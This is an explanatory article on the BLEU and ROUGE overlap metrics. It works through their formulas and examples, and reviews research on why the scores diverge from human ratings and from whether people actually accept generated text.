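# Why BLEU and ROUGE scores can diverge from whether people accept generated text

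## What BLEU and ROUGE compute, and what it means to accept a text

BLEU and ROUGE score computer-generated text by comparing it with a reference text, usually one that a person wrote in advance. Each gives a number between 0 and 1 that rises with the words and word sequences the two texts share. Researchers call such scores overlap metrics. BLEU (bilingual evaluation understudy) dates from 2002 and was designed for machine translation, while ROUGE (recall-oriented understudy for gisting evaluation) dates from 2004 and was designed for summaries. Researchers have since used both for other tasks, including dialogue and code generation.

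Someone who receives a generated text has to decide whether to keep it, correct it or throw it away, and BLEU and ROUGE don't measure that decision. The text can be useless to that person even if it shares nearly all its words with the reference, or good even if it shares hardly any. How much the score and the decision diverge depends on how the formulas count matches and on how a given study defines "accept".

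### Why developers wanted an automatic score

Human judging is slow and expensive. In *BLEU*, Papineni and colleagues noted that judging a translation system by hand could take weeks or months, while its developers changed it daily and needed to weed out bad ideas as they went. They started from the premise that a machine translation is better the closer it is to a professional human one, and offered their score as a stand-in for skilled judges when developers need quick or frequent checks. In *ROUGE*, Lin raised the same problem for summaries, noting that even a simple manual evaluation on the scale of the Document Understanding Conference, a summarisation contest, would take over 3,000 hours. Both Lin and Papineni's group checked their scores against human ratings before recommending them.

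BLEU and ROUGE are still widely used, though the systems they first measured have been replaced. Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, used language models to extract evaluation methods from 14,171 papers at four computational linguistics conferences between 2020 and 2025, then analysed the 3,334 that dealt with open-ended text generation. About 95% of those used automatic metrics. Among the translation papers, 81.5% reported BLEU, and ROUGE was one of the two dominant automatic scores for summarisation. Yang and colleagues attribute part of this inertia to the datasets, which typically supply a single "gold standard" reference for each input. Overlap metrics can score a text against that reference quickly and repeatably. According to *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (2026), the share of papers on long-form generation rose from around 30% to 50% by 2025,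 while the share of all papers with any human evaluation stayed at around 20%.

### BLEU

An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words. For example, "aspirin" is a unigram, "take aspirin" is a bigram, and "take aspirin before" is a trigram. Precision is the share of the generated text's n-grams that also occur in the reference. Recall is the share of the reference's n-grams that also occur in the generated text. A very short text can have perfect precision but almost no recall, and a rambling text can have high recall but poor precision.

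BLEU starts from precision, the share of generated words that also occur in the reference, but limits how often a repeated word can count. Papineni and colleagues give the example of a "translation" that consists of the word "the" seven times, with "The cat is on the mat" as the reference. All seven words occur in the reference, so plain precision is 7/7. BLEU therefore clips each word's count at the number of times the word occurs in the reference. "The" occurs twice there, so the clipped precision is 2/7. With several references, the limit is the word's highest count in any one of them.

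BLEU uses four clipped precisions, p₁ to p₄, for unigrams up to 4-grams. It computes each one over the whole test set, dividing the total number of matches in all sentences by the total number of generated n-grams. Because precision drops steeply as n grows, BLEU combines the four with a geometric mean (the fourth root of their product), in which a given proportional change in any of them has the same effect. It stops at 4-grams because that gave the best agreement with the English-speaking judges in the original study, though 3-grams and 5-grams did about as well.

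Precision alone would let a system win by writing very little. The fragment "of the" scores 2/2 on unigrams and 1/1 on bigrams against any reference that contains it. Recall would be the usual cure, but BLEU allows several references, and a good translation uses only one of their alternative wordings. If the references read "I always do", "I invariably do" and "I perpetually do", the absurd "I always invariably perpetually do" has the best recall. So the authors added a brevity penalty (BP) instead. With c as the length of the generated text and r as the length of the reference (the closest one in length, if there are several):

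BP = 1 if c > r, otherwise e^(1 − r/c)

BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

Because BLEU uses the geometric mean of four precisions, the whole score is zero if any of them is zero. Papineni and colleagues thought this would be extremely rare in a test set of reasonable size. They also warned against reading a BLEU score as an absolute grade. In their test on about 500 sentences, the same translations by one human translator scored 0.3468 against four references and 0.2571 against two.

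### ROUGE

Lin's ROUGE-N divides the number of shared n-grams by the number of n-grams in the reference, so it measures recall. BLEU divides by the number in the generated text. ROUGE-1 counts single words and ROUGE-2 counts bigrams. ROUGE-L uses the longest common subsequence, the longest list of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. Dividing its length by the length of the reference gives recall, and dividing it by the length of the generated text gives precision.

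An example from Lin shows how ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L differ. The reference is "police killed the gunman", and the candidates are "police kill the gunman" and "the gunman kill police". Each candidate shares only the bigram "the gunman" with the reference, so ROUGE-2 gives them the same score. ROUGE-L gives 3/4 to the candidate that keeps the roles correct and 2/4 to the one that reverses them. The ROUGE package also includes variants that give extra weight to unbroken matches or count pairs of words with gaps between them. When there are several references, ROUGE scores the candidate against each and keeps the highest score.

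Many papers now report an F-score, which combines precision P and recall R, usually as F1 = 2PR/(P + R). The 2004 contests used settings that counted only recall. *A Practical Guide for Evaluating LLMs and LLM-Reliant Systems* (Rudd, Andrews and Tully, 2025) describes all three versions as options. It explains that the recall version may not penalise a summary for being too long, while the precision version favours a concise summary even if it misses relevant details. A "ROUGE of 0.4" is therefore hard to interpret without the version stated. All the ROUGE scores in the example below are F1.

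### One reference and two candidates

In this example, the reference is "the patient should not take aspirin before surgery", which has eight words and seven bigrams. Candidate A is "the patient should take aspirin before surgery", and candidate B is "avoid aspirin until after the operation".

| | Candidate A | Candidate B |
|---|---|---|
| Words in the candidate | 7 | 6 |
| Words shared with the reference | 7 | 2 ("aspirin", "the") |
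| ROUGE-1: recall, precision, F1 | 7/8, 7/7, **0.93** | 2/8, 2/6, **0.29** |
| ROUGE-2: recall, precision, F1 | 5/7, 5/6, **0.77** | 0/7, 0/5, **0** |
| ROUGE-L: recall, precision, F1 | 7/8, 7/7, **0.93** | 1/8, 1/6, **0.14** |
| BLEU precisions, p₁ to p₄ | 7/7, 5/6, 3/5, 1/4 | 2/6, 0/5, 0/4, 0/3 |
| Brevity penalty | 0.87 | 0.72 |
| BLEU | **0.52** | **0** |

For A, the product of the four precisions is 0.125 and its fourth root is 0.595. The brevity penalty, e^(1 − 8/7), lowers that to 0.52. B's BLEU is zero because three of its precisions are zero, and even one zero would have been enough. Its ROUGE-L is lower than its ROUGE-1 because "the" comes before "aspirin" in the reference and after it in B, so the longest common subsequence is one word long.

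A patient who followed Candidate A would do what the reference forbids. Candidate B gives the right instruction in other words. A scores far higher under the formulas because the missing "not" is one word in eight and counts no more than "the". Rudd and colleagues describe a similar pair, in which a summary that says Apollo 11 landed on Mars but repeats most of the reference's phrases gets a higher ROUGE score than an accurate summary that uses "main goal" for "primary purpose" and "moon rocks" for "lunar samples".

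BLEU's designers would think this example too harsh. Papineni and colleagues wrote that the score needs to match human judgement only on average over a test corpus, and that scores for individual sentences will often differ from it. They also relied on several references by translators with different styles, which helps here up to a point. If a second reference read "avoid taking aspirin until after the operation", all six of B's words would appear in that seven-word reference, and B's ROUGE-1 would rise from 0.29 to 0.92. Candidate A would still score 0.93, because ROUGE takes the best match, which for A is still the first reference. More references can raise the score of a good paraphrase, but they do not help detect the missing "not".

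### What counts as acceptance

In the broad sense, accepting a generated text means deciding to use it, with or without edits. Few studies observe that whole decision. Most record one of the following.

| What researchers record | What the person does | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A rating | Scores one text on a scale, often from 1 to 5 | Whether that person would use the text |
| A preference | Compares two or more texts for the same input and picks the better | Whether even the better one is good enough |
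| A click on "accept" | Inserts a suggestion into a document or a program | Whether it is still there an hour later |
| Use without edits | Sends or saves the text unchanged | Whether the person checked it |
| A merged code change | Adds a proposed change to a project's shared code | How much people rewrote before merging |

A rating depends heavily on the question the judge is asked. Lin used human scores from judges who estimated how much of a human-written summary each machine summary covered. Because these scores measure how well one text matches another, they are closer to what ROUGE counts than a reader's opinion of whether the summary was useful is.

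People's choices in a preference test can conflict with the attitudes they report in a survey. In *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026), raters compared human-written scientific texts with versions revised by a large language model that had been told to improve them. They tended to favour the model's versions, most strongly on clarity and excitement, but preferred the original for a substantial portion of the texts. When asked for their attitudes, the same participants were generally negative about LLM writing.

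Clicks are the easiest evidence to collect, since the software logs them anyway. They are usually summarised as the acceptance rate, the share of displayed suggestions that users accept. GitHub at first tuned Copilot, its assistant that proposes code as a developer types, for the highest possible rate. GitHub's *The road to better completions* explains that the company changed course because a heavy focus on the rate could favour many short, simple suggestions, such as the end of a word, which are easy to accept but save the developer very little. The company now also tracks "accepted and retained" characters, which count only if the developer leaves them in the code.

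People often revise or discard a suggestion after accepting it. *To Tab or Not to Tab* (2026) analysed logs of students using code completion and classed 71 acceptances as slow. In 53 of them, the student modified the suggestion immediately afterwards. *How Do Developers Edit AI-Generated Code* (Liang, Bairathi and colleagues, 2026) used records from more than 1,000 working developers, who abandoned 31% of accepted completions within 15 minutes. *Does AI Assistance Leave a Temporal Fingerprint?* (2026) compared programmers with writers. Only 13.7% of the code spans that programmers accepted from autocomplete survived intact, whereas 92.8% of the characters that AI inserted into prose were still in the final document. The two figures use different units, and the paper cautions that the groups also differed in genre, population and length of suggestion. Still, accepting a suggestion in a code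 editor does not predict the same thing about the finished work as accepting one in a word processor.

Use without edits is a stricter test of acceptance than a click, but it should be paired with a measure of how much people edit. *Send to which account?* (2025) evaluates a system that drafts messages to scammers for human operators to review. Its "human acceptance rate" is the number of messages that operators left unedited, divided by the number they reviewed. The paper also reports the average Levenshtein distance between draft and final version, which counts single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions. However, edit distance is a poor measure of how serious a mistake is. Candidate A in the aspirin example becomes correct when an editor inserts "not" and a space, a distance of four. An editor who only dislikes a draft's style may change hundreds of characters in a text that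 was already safe to send.

When a developer proposes a change, someone responsible for the project decides whether to merge it into the shared code, often after automatic tests and several rounds of revision. A merged change may therefore contain a good deal of human rewriting, and a maintainer may reject working code because the project does not need it. Test results are a separate measurement, which researchers usually report as pass@k, the chance that at least one of k generated programs passes. GitHub found that results from running code do not always match what developers prefer.

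The same suggestion can succeed at one point in this chain and fail at another. A developer may accept ten lines to read them in place, rate them as decent, and then delete them because a library already does the job. That suggestion counts as a success in the click log but a failure in the retention log. When a study reports that a metric does or does not follow acceptance, the result applies to the kind of acceptance the study recorded.

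### Correlation, for single outputs and for whole systems

To test a metric, researchers usually compute its correlation with human scores. A correlation coefficient runs from −1 to 1. It is 1 when the two sets of scores rise together perfectly, 0 when they show no such relation, and −1 when one falls as the other rises. Pearson's r measures how close the relation is to a straight line. For metric scores x and human scores y, with averages x̄ and ȳ:

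r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √( Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)² )

Spearman's ρ compares only the rank orders of the two sets. Kendall's τ compares the number of pairs that the two sets order the same way with the number they order differently.

The result also depends on what each data point represents. In an output-level correlation, each point is one generated text. In a system-level correlation, each point is one system (a model or program under test), with its scores averaged across its texts. Suppose three systems each summarise the same two articles, and each summary gets a metric score and a human rating from 1 to 5.

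| System | Article 1: metric, human | Article 2: metric, human | Average: metric, human |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.20, 3 | 0.40, 1 | 0.30, 2 |
| Y | 0.50, 2 | 0.30, 4 | 0.40, 3 |
| Z | 0.50, 4 | 0.50, 4 | 0.50, 4 |

The averages lie on a straight line, so the system-level correlation is exactly 1. For the six single summaries, the products in the numerator of Pearson's formula are 0, 0, −0.1, −0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, which sum to zero, so the output-level correlation is 0. A developer who used the metric to find the best system would correctly choose Z. An editor who has one summary of article 1 and its score of 0.50 can't tell from the score whether people rated the summary 2 or 4, because a summary with each rating got that score.

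Averaging works in this table because the metric's errors on the two articles cancel out. Papineni and colleagues relied on the same effect for BLEU. They expected unlucky wordings to even out as long as the metric treated all systems similarly and the references came from translators with different styles. If one system habitually paraphrases and another habitually copies, the errors are all in the same direction and averaging does not remove them.

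Output-level correlations also come in several forms. In *Analyzing and Evaluating Correlation Measures in NLG Meta-Evaluation*, Gao, Hu and colleagues (2024) distinguish a single correlation over all outputs pooled together, the average of the correlations across systems for each input, and the average of the correlations across inputs for each system. Adding the system level gives four groupings, and using three correlation coefficients with each gives twelve measures. On SummEval, a widely used set of rated summaries, no two of the twelve measures ranked the metrics in exactly the same order.

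System-level correlations are also computed from few data points. SummEval has 16 systems and 100 inputs, so a system-level coefficient uses 16 pairs of numbers, while the pooled one uses 1,600. Lin notes that with ten systems, a Pearson correlation must exceed 0.632 to be significant at the 95% level. Gao and colleagues randomly split each of 30 sets of ratings into halves 1,000 times, ranked 32 metrics on each half and compared the two rankings. Agreement between halves averaged 0.77 with all outputs pooled and Pearson's r, but 0.49 at system level with Kendall's τ, so the choice of which inputs people rated could reorder the metrics considerably.

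## How the formulas misjudge texts

In the aspirin example, a dangerous instruction scored higher than a correct one. Such results have several causes, some in the formulas and others in the reference texts. Analysing the formulas can prove that a score and a reader's judgement may diverge, since one counterexample is enough. Finding out how often they diverge in practice takes ratings or records of use, because an invented counterexample may be one that no real system would write.

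### One reference among many good answers

Most inputs have many good outputs, and the reference is only one of them. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025), a paper on detecting false answers from language models, includes a question about what a topographic map shows. The reference answer is "Relief", and a model answered "Elevation". The answer is acceptable but shares no word with the reference, so its ROUGE score is zero.

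A correct answer can also score poorly because it is a full sentence. Asked when *Pride and Prejudice* was written, a model replied with a twelve-word sentence ending in "1813", while the reference was just "1813". Recall is 1/1, but precision is 1/12, so the ROUGE-L F1 is 0.15. Researchers in this field often count an answer as correct only if its ROUGE-L reaches 0.3, so they would count this one as incorrect.

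A ROUGE result can depend more on an answer's format than on its correctness. In the same paper, Mistral 7B, a small open model, answered 3,610 questions from Google searches, first without examples and then with five sample answers that showed the short format. With the samples, the share of answers that passed the ROUGE threshold rose from 7.8% to 20.9%, while the share that an LLM judge (a language model prompted to grade answers) marked correct fell from 39.0% to 35.8%.

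According to *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (2025), widely used code for ROUGE-2 and BLEU returns zero whenever either text is shorter than the n-gram length, which is two words for ROUGE-2 and four for BLEU. A one-word answer therefore scores zero even if it matches the reference exactly.

With longer texts, even skilled writers share few phrases. *References Matter* (2025) used three collections with several human summaries of each document and scored every human summary against the others, and the average ROUGE-L was only 0.29, 0.27 and 0.25. The choice of reference also affected which system came out best. The researchers drew one human reference per document at random, ranked the systems, and repeated this 100 times. On SummEval, with 20 systems, the average Kendall's τ between two rankings was 0.62 for ROUGE-L and 0.38 for BLEU. Two laboratories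 with equally good references could easily disagree about which system was better.

Agreement improved as the researchers added references, but ROUGE needed five to ten of them to become as stable as BERTScore was with one. BERTScore compares words by a language model's representations of their meaning. Most summarisation datasets supply only one reference. Extra references also create new ways for a bad text to score well. *Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in Machine Translation Research* (Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn, 2006) gives the example of two translators who choose "carry" and "take" for the same source word. A translation that contains both words gets credit for both.

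### Every word has the same weight

Suppose the reference is "Profits rose sharply in the first quarter". One candidate replaces "rose" with "climbed" and another replaces it with "fell". Both candidates share six of the reference's seven words, so each scores 0.86 on ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L. Both lose the same two bigrams, so each scores 0.67 on ROUGE-2, and each scores 0.64 on BLEU. No formula that counts exact matches can distinguish the synonym from the error, because the changed word is in the same place.

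Whether someone can use a text often depends on single words, such as a number, a name or a "not". In a 50-word summary, one wrong figure lowers ROUGE-1 by 0.02. In a short answer it lowers the score more, though not always enough for the answer to be marked wrong. One question in *The Illusion of Progress* asks how many episodes a television season had. The wrong answer "23 episodes" shares one of its two words with the reference "24 episodes", so it scores 0.5, well above the 0.3 threshold.

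*On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) includes five systems' summaries of a BBC article about Zac Goldsmith, who had just become the Conservative candidate for mayor of London. In one summary, "UKIP leader Nigel Goldsmith" had won the mayoralty. The party, the first name and the event were all wrong, yet the summary's ROUGE-1 score was 0.46. The system that wrote it averaged 0.30 over 500 articles, and the best system in the study averaged 0.38. The accurate summary of the article scored higher, at 0.67. But judged by its score alone, the false summary would look like one of that system's better ones.

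### Word order

Good translations may put the same phrases in different orders, so BLEU ignores where in a sentence a matching n-gram occurs. Callison-Burch and colleagues showed how much disorder this permits, using a machine translation of a sentence about a man's transfer to a plane bound for Miami. The translation has 18 tokens, counting punctuation marks, and therefore 17 bigrams, ten of which occur in at least one of the four references.

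Cut the sentence at each of the seven bigrams that match nothing. That leaves eight pieces: "appeared calm", "when", "he was", "taken", "to the American plane", a comma, "which will", and "to Miami, Florida" with its full stop. Now shuffle the pieces. Any trigram or 4-gram that matches a reference consists of matching bigrams, so it lies wholly inside one piece and survives the move. The words and the length stay the same, so the unigram precision and the brevity penalty do too. None of the four precisions can fall, and neither can BLEU. A sentence of k tokens with b matching bigrams has k − b pieces, and the number of possible orders is

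(k − b)! = (18 − 10)! = 8! = 40,320

One machine translation from a 2005 contest can be reordered to begin "which will he was, when taken" and end "to the American plane to Miami, Florida" without changing its BLEU score. Some sentences from a leading system in the same contest had more than 10⁷³ such orders, which is possible only if a sentence is split into at least 55 pieces. Some words can also be replaced without lowering the score. "When" and "taken" appear in none of the reference translations, so they add nothing to the score, and a translator could replace them with "black" and "helicopters".

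As a translation approaches a reference, there are fewer ways to rearrange its pieces without lowering its BLEU score, since an exact copy is a single piece. In the aspirin example, the dangerous Candidate A has only two pieces, which can go in two orders. The correct Candidate B has no matching bigrams, so its six words can go in any of 720 orders, all with a BLEU of zero. The argument therefore applies most strongly to poor translations and free paraphrases.

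Sentences of very different quality can share a BLEU score, so a higher score does not guarantee a better translation. Callison-Burch and colleagues called this a theoretical point about artificial sentences, but they also found a milder case in real output from the contest. The reference said that an Iranian official would boycott a conference. One translation said he "will not attend", and judges gave it 5 and 4 out of 5 for how much of the meaning it kept. Another left out the boycott and got 3 and 2. The poorer translation had more matching unigrams (27 against 24) and bigrams (20 against 19), the same number of trigrams, and fewer 4-grams (10 against 12).

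ROUGE-1 ignores word order, so it does not measure grammar or phrase structure, as *WILSON* (2026) notes in discussing metrics for pathology reports. ROUGE-L takes order into account across the whole text, so shuffling the words usually lowers the score. But it can still give the same score to a text with "climbed" and one with "fell" when the reference has "rose".

### Where reference summaries come from

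Developers usually treat the reference as correct. Way (2018), in *Quality expectations of machine translation*, points out that professional translators make mistakes, and that some of those mistakes end up in the reference translations used to score systems. Summarisation has a more basic problem, because its best-known references were not written as model summaries.

CNN/DailyMail, a collection of news articles from those two outlets, began as a reading comprehension test for machines. *Teaching Machines to Read and Comprehend* (2015) introduced it as articles with questions, which were made from bullet points that the news sites published with the articles (Chen, Bolton and Manning, 2016, *A Thorough Examination of the CNN/Daily Mail Reading Comprehension Task*). Summarisation researchers later joined each article's bullet points into one text and used that as the reference. *Survey on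 Abstractive Text Summarization* (2024) lists this joining among the dataset's faults because it makes the references less coherent and relevant. *Facet-Aware Evaluation for Extractive Summarization* (2019) reports that the article text sometimes includes titles and image captions by mistake, and that a sentence that nearly repeats a caption is very likely to appear in the reference.

*References Matter* tested these references by scoring them as if a system had written them. For 100 articles, the researchers compared the originals with ten summaries per article that crowd workers had written for the purpose. On the n-gram metrics, the originals scored below every system's output in all cases but one. Overlap is weak evidence of quality here, since a good summary with unusual wording would also score low, and on BERTScore the originals came close to the summaries by large language models.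 Even so, a system that summarises the way the crowd workers did will score lower against the original references than against theirs.

For the XSum dataset of 226,711 BBC articles, Narayan, Cohen and Lapata (2018), in *Don't Give Me the Details, Just the Summary!*, used each article's introductory sentence as the reference and gave systems the rest as input. They wanted a task that a system could not solve by copying sentences. About 83% of the references' bigrams do not occur in the rest of the article, compared with 54% for CNN. Even copying the single sentence that best matched the reference averaged only 0.09 on ROUGE-2.

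An opening sentence often contains facts that the rest of the article doesn't repeat. Maynez and colleagues had three trained annotators check the references for 500 XSum articles. In 76.9% of the references, all three marked at least one word as unsupported by the article. The journalists' additions were presumably true, but a summary that keeps to the article can match them only by luck. In the Goldsmith example, the reference gives the year of the election as 2016 and the article does not. One system's summary included the year anyway and got credit for it, though the summary also called the candidate "Zac Goldwin" and said he was seeking the Labour nomination.

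Systems trained on XSum also inherit its format, in which each article's first sentence has been removed. Articles in ordinary use still have that sentence. In *News Summarization and Evaluation in the Era of GPT-3*, Goyal, Li and Durrett (2022) gave complete BBC articles to such a system before a preference test. It produced very poor output, such as a caption credit, for about 30% of them.

### What the score leaves out

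BLEU and ROUGE compare a generated text only with a reference. Suppose the reference is "The council approved the new bridge", and a summary adds "at a cost of £4 million". The extra words lower precision by the same amount whether the article gives that figure or the system invented it. A reader could quickly tell the difference by checking the article. Way makes a similar complaint about translation, where newer systems sometimes produce a fluent sentence that does not translate the source at all.

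The formulas also don't account for the reader's purpose. Way argues that the quality a translation needs depends on its use and on how long people will consult it. A traveller may accept a rough translation of a hotel review, while a manufacturer would reject a safety manual translated to the same standard, whatever the two BLEU scores. Similarly, Goyal and colleagues point out that readers can want very different information from a summary of the same article, and that no single generic summary will serve them all.

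BLEU and ROUGE scores also don't measure how much work it takes to correct a text. An editor needs to change only one word to correct "Profits fell sharply", but must first check the accounts to find the error. "Profits climbed sharply" has the same score and needs no change. Counting edits would not measure this work well either, since Way cites research in which only about half of translators' changes to machine output corrected mistakes. The others concerned things like word choice, order and punctuation.

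### The best possible ROUGE score

A ROUGE score of 0.4 is easier to interpret if you know the highest score that was possible. In *The limits of automatic summarisation according to ROUGE*, Schluter (2017) considered extractive summaries, which consist of sentences copied from the source. She proved that choosing the sentences with the highest possible ROUGE score, given the reference and a length limit, is NP-hard. No known method solves every case of an NP-hard problem quickly, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

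The proof turns a known NP-hard problem into a summarisation task. The problem is to choose k points in a network where every point has exactly three neighbours, so that the chosen points and their neighbours cover as much of the network as possible. In the summarisation version, each point is a word, and each point also has a four-word "sentence" made up of that point and its neighbours. The reference lists every word once, and the length limit is 4k words, enough for k sentences. ROUGE-1 is then the share of the network's points that the chosen sentences cover. A quick way to find the highest-scoring summary would therefore also solve the network problem quickly. Schluter extended the proof to longer n-grams by padding the sentences with a dummy word.

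The theorem concerns the worst case, and real documents proved much easier. Schluter compared an exact solver with a greedy method that keeps adding the sentence that raises ROUGE most for its length. On news articles from the 2004 Document Understanding Conference, the greedy method reached a ROUGE-1 of 0.505 and the exact solver 0.499. On European court judgments, the greedy method reached 0.836 and the exact solver 0.842. The greedy method could score higher on the news articles because the ROUGE software cut its last sentence to fit the length limit, while the exact solver had to use whole sentences. So the theorem does little to explain why scores and readers disagree. The large difference between the two datasets is more useful, because it means the same ROUGE score can be near the ceiling for one kind of document and far below it for another.

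Schluter also argues that averaging scores over several references can make a perfect score impossible for any summary, copied or not. Lin's rule for several references keeps the best match, but Schluter describes averaging as standard practice. Suppose the references are "stop the trial" and "halt the trial" and the limit is three words. "Stop the trial" scores 3/3 against one and 2/3 against the other, for an average of 0.83, and no three-word text can do better. In one set of articles that Schluter examined, a single reference contained about 60 different word stems and all the references together contained about 160. Of those 160, 136 could earn only partial credit.

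Human-written summaries can score low on ROUGE. When Schluter scored one human summary of the 2004 news articles against the other three, it got 0.40 on ROUGE-1 and 0.09 on ROUGE-2. She used no quality ratings, so we can't tell from these scores whether readers would have liked the summaries. Human scores are also a poor guide to the highest possible score. A greedy program that could consult the references beat the human writers' ROUGE-1 by about 0.1 using sentences copied from the articles.

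## Overlap scores compared with human ratings

Correlations between BLEU or ROUGE scores and human ratings range from 0.99 to below zero across studies. Part of that range comes from the formulas, and much of the rest depends on which systems the researchers compared, what they asked the raters, and who wrote the references.

### BLEU's original test

Papineni and colleagues tested BLEU on five English translations of Chinese news stories. Three came from commercial programs and two from people, one of whom was a native English speaker and the other a native speaker of neither language. Ten native English speakers and ten native Chinese speakers living in the United States rated 50 sentences in all five versions, from 1 (very bad) to 5 (very good). The native English speakers judged only readability and fluency. At the system level, BLEU correlated at 0.99 with their ratings and at 0.96 with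 those of the native Chinese speakers.

Each coefficient is calculated from only five points, in two clusters. The programs had BLEU scores of 0.05, 0.08 and 0.09, and the people had 0.19 and 0.26. If the judges had noticed only whether a person or a program wrote the translation, and had given all three programs one rating and both people a higher one, the correlation with these BLEU scores would still have been 0.95.

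The finer comparisons are better evidence. Both groups of judges found the third program slightly better than the second, consistent with their BLEU scores, but the groups disagreed about the two human translators. The English speakers clearly preferred the native English speaker's work, which also had the higher BLEU score, while the Chinese speakers could not reliably tell the two apart. Papineni and colleagues suggest that the Chinese speakers paid more attention to meaning than to fluency. BLEU agreed more closely with the English speakers, who could not check the translations against the original.

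### Systems that translate in different ways

BLEU and human ratings disagreed more in the 2005 contest that supplied the previous section's shuffled sentences. Callison-Burch and colleagues found that the Arabic–English entry with the best human ratings ranked only sixth by BLEU. Two judges had rated every sentence for fluency and for adequacy, meaning how much of the reference's content it kept. Across seven entries, R² (the square of Pearson's r) between BLEU and the human ratings was 0.14 for adequacy and 0.002 for fluency. Without the top-rated entry, these values rose to 0.87 and 0.74.

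For the entry that BLEU undervalued, English speakers had chosen among alternative machine translations of each phrase and then edited the result. The other six entries were fully automatic statistical systems trained on the same texts, and most of their developers had tuned them to raise BLEU.

Callison-Burch and colleagues then looked for the same effect in a fully automatic system. They compared Systran, which translates by hand-written rules, with two statistical systems trained on proceedings of the European Parliament. One statistical system learned from all the data, 14 to 15 million words per language. The other learned from one sixty-fourth of it and had a BLEU score just above Systran's. Three judges then rated English translations of 300 French sentences, and Systran's ratings were far higher than its BLEU score would have predicted. The references also came from the parliamentary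 proceedings, so the statistical systems, unlike Systran, had learned the references' typical phrasing.

The researchers concluded that BLEU is suitable for tracking changes to one system or comparing systems that work alike. They advised against using it to compare systems with very different methods or to detect improvements that affect only a few sentences.

### Clear writing and correct content

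Translation systems all receive the same content to express, but many other programs must also decide what to include. Reiter and Belz (2009), in *An Investigation into the Validity of Some Metrics*, studied such programs, which wrote short descriptions of the wind for offshore oil rigs.

The main experiment compared seven sources of text: professional forecasters and six programs. Fourteen experienced readers of rig forecasts saw the weather data and rated texts for 14 dates on a seven-point scale, once for clarity and once for accuracy. Three meteorologists wrote the reference texts from the same data. The table gives system-level Pearson correlations. NIST is a variant of BLEU that gives more weight to rare n-grams.

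| Metric | Clarity, all seven sources | Accuracy, all seven sources | Clarity, five sources with the same content | Accuracy, five sources with the same content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.58 | −0.28 | 0.86 | 0.50 |
| ROUGE-2 | 0.40 | −0.38 | 0.55 | 0.29 |
| NIST | 0.70 | −0.12 | 0.96 | 0.68 |

No metric correlated significantly with accuracy in any grouping. Readers rated SumTime, a program with hand-written rules, highest for both clarity and accuracy, above the professional forecasters. It ranked fifth of seven by BLEU, and its ROUGE-2 score was slightly below that of a program that picked its phrasing rules at random. A simple template program came second for accuracy but last on all the metrics.

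Differences between the references help to explain this. Working from the same data for one date, a meteorologist wrote that the wind would fall to "10 OR LESS BY LATE AFTERNOON", while another ended with "VARIABLE LESS THAN 05 KNOTS BY MIDNIGHT". A program that mentions a third, equally valid detail gets no credit for it.

In an earlier experiment in the same paper, the meteorologists produced the references by rewriting the professional forecasts, which favoured those forecasts in the scoring. The original forecasts had a BLEU score of 0.95, far above any program's, but nine expert readers ranked them third of six. BLEU's correlation with the readers' ratings was 0.46 with the professional forecasts included and 0.70 without them.

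Reiter and Belz had only seven data points and used lenient significance tests. They say that none of their correlations would pass a stricter test. But their explanation does not depend on the exact coefficients. A reference-based score measures how closely a text resembles what a writer would produce, and writers do not always produce what serves readers best.

*A Structured Review of the Validity of BLEU* (Reiter, 2018) covers 284 correlations from 34 papers. The evidence supports using BLEU for diagnostic evaluation of machine translation systems, its original purpose. It does not support using BLEU for other kinds of generated text, for judging single texts, or for testing scientific hypotheses.

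### How a few bad systems inflate a correlation

The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) runs an annual contest in which people rate translation systems, and researchers use those ratings to test metrics. *Tangled up in BLEU* (Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, 2020), citing Reiter's review, notes that BLEU hardly changed between 2006 and 2016, but its correlation with WMT's ratings for English and German changed every year. The paper suggests that strong rule-based systems, which tend to get low BLEU scores, kept the correlation low for most of 2006 to 2012.

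Their own study examines the opposite error, in which a very bad system makes a metric look better than it is. In this invented example, people rate five systems from 0 to 100.

| System | BLEU × 100 | Human rating |
|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 71 |
| B | 31 | 69 |
| C | 32 | 69 |
| D | 33 | 71 |
| E | 10 | 40 |

For systems A to D, Pearson's r between BLEU scores and human ratings is exactly 0, so BLEU doesn't help choose among them. Adding system E, which is clearly the worst even without a metric, raises r to 0.99. E is so far from the others that the best-fitting line runs from E to the cluster of A to D, and the lack of correlation within that cluster has little effect on r.

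Mathur and colleagues remove such outliers with a rule based on medians, because one extreme value can distort an average. For human ratings s:

MAD = 1.483 × median(|s − median(s)|)

z = (s − median(s)) / MAD

A system is discarded if its z is above 2.5 or below −2.5. In the example, the median rating is 69 and the distances from it are 2, 0, 0, 2 and 29. The median distance is 2, which gives a scaled MAD of 2.97. System E's z is −9.8, so it is discarded. The other systems' z values are all between −0.7 and 0.7.

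The researchers applied this rule to WMT's 2019 data, in which raters had scored translations from 0 to 100. For English–German, removing two of the 22 systems lowered BLEU's correlation with the raters' scores from 0.97 to 0.81. For English–Kazakh, removing two of 11 lowered it from 0.85 to 0.58. The English–German correlation for YiSi-2, a metric that compares a translation with the source text instead of a reference, fell from 0.92 to −0.01.

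Outliers can also lower a metric's correlation with human ratings. For Gujarati–English, BLEU's correlation rose from 0.83 to 0.97 when one bad system was removed, because BLEU had scored that system too high. The edited entry in the 2005 contest similarly hid a strong correlation among the other six entries. Mathur and colleagues recommend removing outliers before computing Pearson's r, but warn against reporting only the result without them.

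The correlation between metric scores and human ratings is unstable when very few systems are compared, even without outliers. BLEU correlated perfectly with the human ratings among the German–English systems that people ranked second to fifth, but the correlation was −1 among the top four. Earlier analysts had taken such drops as a sign that metrics fail on the best systems. Mathur and colleagues found similar swings at every level of quality and thought there were too few systems to tell whether metrics do worse on the best ones.

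### Choosing between two systems

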